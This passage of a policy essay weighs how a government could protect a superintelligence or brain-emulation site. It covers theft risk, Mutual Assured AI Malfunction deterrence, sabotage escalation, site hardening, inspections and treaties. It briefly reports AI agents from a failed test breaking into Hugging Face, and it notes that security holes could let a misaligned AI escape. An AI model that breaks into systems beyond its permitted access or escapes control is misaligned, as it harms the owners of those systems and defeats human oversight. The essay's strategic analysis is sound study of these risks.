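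A company has less right than a government to accept this risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Nevo argues that AI companies tend to spend too little on security because they bear only a fraction of the damage from a compromised system. A government at least answers to its voters, but the theft of a superintelligence could also harm people in other countries, who have no vote in its elections.

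Spreading the risk means using different staff, suppliers and power grids as well as different places, so that one cause can't defeat every site. This works better against destruction than against theft, because a thief needs to succeed at only one site. The owner can also keep the most capable model encrypted when nobody needs it. If it ran one day in ten, thieves would have much less time to reach a readable copy.

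If a single theft would be catastrophic, the remaining risk may be too high even after all this, in which case the government should not build, or should at least wait. Nevo judges that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo proposes developing the security technology now, starting with small sites that run finished models but don't do the main training, so that the government can tighten security quickly if it has to. Nevo says this need not slow AI down. But it works only if the government acts in time, because new defences can't recover a model that has already been stolen. It would be safer to forbid training any model above a set level of capability until the site has passed specified tests.

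The case for waiting is stronger for an emulation. The person whose brain is scanned can agree to the risk beforehand, but a captor would question the emulation, which would have no way to withdraw. The main argument against waiting is that a rival might not wait, which better physical security can't prevent.

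## Could deterrence or agreements protect the site where walls cannot?

A government that can't protect its site from a rival's attack can still try to dissuade the rival, either by threatening to retaliate or by agreeing to rules that make an attack seem unnecessary. The best-known proposal for superintelligence relies on a different threat, in which each state stays able to wreck the other's project, so both hold back.

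### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

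*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If that state lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. Because both outcomes threaten them, the rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects sabotage should be more hesitant to race ahead alone.

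The most worrying step is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

A rival can escalate in steps, first by spying and then by secretly sabotaging training runs. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, then missile strikes, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

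For deterrence to be stable, each state has to make clear which projects it won't tolerate and how it would respond. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They also advise against hardening the sites. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

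MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, and Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the two. For the prediction, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

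These are one analyst's guesses, but they are worse for the site than the 25% suggests. The chance of serious sabotage would be 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and the overall chance that sabotage happens and the United States doesn't back down would be 17%.

### Would a rival know when to act?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less equipment than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress might also come too quickly for anyone to report in time, or at several laboratories at once. A spy who can monitor a project can usually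 steal from it too, so monitoring causes alarm.

Arnold expects errors in both directions. A state might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a new design and do nothing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also cites the difficulty of seeing a rival approach the threshold as a limit of the nuclear comparison.

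In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would help. The first point is correct but doesn't fully answer Arnold, because a state that has prepared its sabotage and promised to use it will probably act on a mistaken report sooner than one that hasn't.

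Even with perfect information, a rival might not know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while an AI project can advance in many small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

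Hendrycks and Khoja set the limit at a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation without human help, but they argue that limits don't have to be exact. They point out that American generals have never specified which cyber-attack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. This is weak evidence, since few states have had much reason to black out the United States in peacetime. Delaney has a better example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if NATO countries never shot any down.

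The reply is therefore right that vague threats can deter. But the vagueness is awkward for the site's operators, who might add a new hall for good commercial reasons without knowing that a rival considers it the last step.

### How much time would sabotage buy?

Hendrycks and Khoja think leading AI projects are easy to damage because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. This applies to a gigawatt site, but much less to an emulation or a stored copy of a model.

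Wildeford and Delaney answer that the owner can rebuild, or move the training elsewhere. MIRI similarly points out that developers can restore software from a copy saved before the sabotage. Its essay also describes exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotage each other's AI projects, but the writer had not seen this stop AI development in any game. He admits that the sample is small.

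Destroying processors may achieve less than it seems to. If a country's stock of AI processors doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the chip factories working, new processors will keep arriving at the old rate.

| Time after the attack | Stock without the attack | Stock with the attack | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | 10 months |
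| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | 2 months |

Within a year of the attack, the country would have more processors than it had before. Its government could recover faster by giving the surviving processors to its leading project. The delay would be much longer if the attacker also destroyed the chip factories, or if investors stopped paying for new data centres.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to MAIM as a national strategy, but it doesn't help a government that has gathered its best models, researchers and processors at one site, because an attacker would have to hit only one target instead of hundreds.

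Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a project, because the owner has to spend money on protection and may choose a safer research method to avoid provoking another attack. That is true for a rival that wants to slow the project. But a state that expects to be permanently subjugated wants a delay of more than a few months, and MIRI argues that it would have to threaten things other than AI to get one, which is far more dangerous.

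### Would the attacks stay small?

The United States warned in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might not dare to begin escalating at all. Mazarr worries about the opposite, and he and two RAND colleagues had earlier predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

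Hendrycks and Khoja think that small early steps reduce this danger, because the victim learns that it has crossed a line even if the attack does little damage. In the same essay, they also say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, since sabotage ruins a training run no matter who did it.

These two replies conflict. Anonymous sabotage may cause delay, but it can't deliver a warning, and the victim may well blame faulty hardware. To send a warning, a saboteur has to reveal who he is and what he objects to, and then the victim knows whom to retaliate against. Their reply on escalation is the least convincing of all.

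### Does hardening the site provoke an attack?

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, building thick walls and air defences may frighten a rival into attacking before the work is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate gives others ample proof of its hostile intentions.

Mazarr recommends almost the reverse. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and both countries to promise not to attack each other's. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment will give one side absolute power. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also favour resilience because they think making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt would help deter conflict.

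Both sides appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the limits on missile defence, while Mazarr points out that peace depended on each side having nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. These precedents are consistent, because strategists worried about defences that might let one side attack safely but welcomed protection for weapons meant for retaliation. A superintelligence, however, might be used for either attack or retaliation, and if it could disable a rival's nuclear forces, the site's walls would be protecting a first-strike weapon.

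A numerical example makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the rival would lose 1 unit in a war and 4 units if the site's owner dominated it. Suppose also that the project has a 50% chance of becoming dangerous, and that if the rival waits, it will find out in time to attack. The table shows the rival's expected loss from each choice.

| Site | Chance that an attack works | Attack now | Wait | Rival's better choice |
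|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left vulnerable | 80% now and later | 1.4 | 0.9 | Wait, then attack only if necessary |
| Being hardened | 80% now, 20% later | 1.4 | 2.0 | Attack now |
| Already hardened | 20% now and later | 2.6 | 2.0 | Don't attack |

In the top row, attacking now has an expected loss of 1.4, which is 1 for the war plus 0.4 (0.2 × 0.5 × 4) for the chance that the attack fails and the project proves dangerous. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.9, or 0.5 × (1 + 0.2 × 4), because half the time the rival never has to fight. In the other two rows, a later attack is so unlikely to work that the rival would do better to accept domination, so waiting has an expected loss of 2.0 (0.5 × 4).

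On these assumptions, hardening the site is dangerous when the rival can see it happening and still stop it. A planner who wants strong walls should therefore build them before the site holds anything a rival would start a war over, and the worst time to add them would be the final year of a race.

The top row also depends on the rival being able to find out whether the project is dangerous. If it can't, its options are attacking blindly (1.4) and never attacking (2.0), so it attacks. Leaving a site vulnerable therefore keeps the peace only if the rival can see what is happening inside.

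If the rival would lose 3 units from war instead of 1, it would lose 3.4 units by attacking the half-hardened site and still lose 2.0 by waiting, so a rival with enough to lose from war doesn't attack early, whatever the builders are doing.

### What evidence would settle it?

Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is a partial test of whether hardening a site provokes an early attack. In 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that moving centrifuges into the mountain would soon put Iran's programme in a "zone of immunity", and used this to argue for acting soon. Hardening therefore did create pressure for an early attack, but Israel didn't attack Iran's nuclear plants from the air until 13 years later, in June 2025. The United States then bombed Fordow itself.

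One case isn't enough to show whether hardening a site provokes an attack or deters it, and an enrichment plant is a much more familiar danger than a superintelligence. The data-centre strikes of 2026 are also weak evidence, because the attackers were already at war. A rival's private discussions would be better evidence. If its military planners had set a date after which an attack would no longer work, and were urging their leaders to act before then, hardening would be provoking them. If they had dropped the attack from their plans because the site was too strong, hardening would be deterring them. Exercises could test the same question more easily, by giving different teams of officials the same crisis with a vulnerable site, a finished bunker, or a bunker still under construction.

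The argument for MAIM also depends on the speed of AI progress. A rival that sees small, uneven gains for several years, as Mazarr expects, has little reason to hurry. The argument would look much stronger if AIs began to improve themselves and a lead of weeks started to grow quickly.

Meanwhile, planners should keep security tight and admit inspectors, which would be much safer than leaving security holes for rivals to look through. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see in. But holes that let in a rival's spies also let in thieves, and may let a misaligned AI out.

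### Retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and commits to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear limits.

Threatening retaliation increases the losses from war in the calculation above. It works best against attacks that are easy to trace, such as a missile strike, and badly against a bribed engineer or a poisoned dataset, because the government may not know whom to punish. A rival who believes the threat may therefore switch from missiles to quieter methods, which is an improvement, but the site must still defend against those methods.

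Hiding progress could undo the benefit, because a rival that can't see the project may assume the worst when tensions are high.

### Inspection

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to agreements, because states would rather have inspectors than a permanent emergency. They mention devices that confirm where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

MIRI objects that this is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to attack dangerous projects, but without inspections it can't tell which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with their own spying and move on to inspections later. This partly works, because states can already use satellites to find a gigawatt data centre and estimate its power use without anyone's permission, but satellites can't show what the computers are doing.

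How often inspectors must visit depends on how quickly AI could advance. Suppose they make 12 surprise visits a year, on randomly chosen days, and always recognise a forbidden project. If the project takes 90 days, the chance that at least one visit catches it is 1 − (1 − 90/365)¹², or about 97%. If it takes two weeks, the chance falls to about 37%. MIRI notes that some people find very fast recursive self-improvement plausible, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If it is very fast, occasional visits would probably miss the project, and inspectors would need instruments that run all the time.

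MIRI would rather set limits much earlier, on advanced chip factories or on how much computing power a country gathers in data centres. Such limits are easier to monitor and leave more time to respond. However, everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Any inspection risks leaking secrets short enough for a visitor to memorise. Foreign engineers would learn less from checking recorded fingerprints of the traffic on the site's cables than from reading the code. For an emulation, inspectors could verify the number of processors and running copies without searching its memories.

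### Channels for reporting incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents. The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

Such a channel is useful mainly when something has gone wrong and nobody yet knows why. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese government laboratory instead of Hugging Face, a quick admission that the attack came from a failed test could have stopped a crisis. Chinese officials might not believe the message at first, but they could check it against their own records.

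The owner of a secret site would find it difficult to explain an incident, because it would have to admit that the site exists, or at least that its safeguards failed. The government should decide beforehand who may send a message, what it may disclose, and how soon it must go out, because secrecy rules will otherwise delay it by days. A channel also does nothing about deliberate sabotage, and a state could use it to lie.

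Mazarr proposes mutual promises not to attack AI projects, which would have a similar weakness. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks they would be a basis for further measures, including cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

### A treaty enforced by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made a much more drastic proposal in *Time* in 2023. He called for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, with signatories willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke its terms.

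Supporters of an international ban on large concentrations of computing power think a superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it, because nobody yet knows how to control one. A ban that applied to every country would remove the main excuse for racing. It would also give warning, because a limit on computing power is clearer than a threat to act when a rival gets too close to superintelligence.

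Critics doubt that it would work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary rivals to refuse a voluntary halt unless others can detect cheating and stop it. The airstrikes Yudkowsky proposes are meant to stop cheating, but they raise the same danger as MAIM if the cheat has nuclear weapons. MIRI identifies another assumption, that outsiders can monitor and interrupt progress at some level before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. There may be no such level if better algorithms let a small, hidden cluster do the work of a large one.

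A country that never signed would also see the airstrike as an ordinary act of war. The enforcers would have a stronger case if they had offered it membership, inspected their own data centres under the same rules, and tried sanctions first.

Under such a treaty, the government's site might itself be a forbidden data centre. If the treaty allowed some secure sites for research, the owner would have to declare the site and accept inspection, and could expect questions about any bunker that seemed designed to survive enforcement. The drafters would also have to say whether the limits cover emulations. A limit based only on computing power might treat a hall running one emulated person the same as a hall training a superintelligence, and enforcing it by bombing could kill the emulated person.
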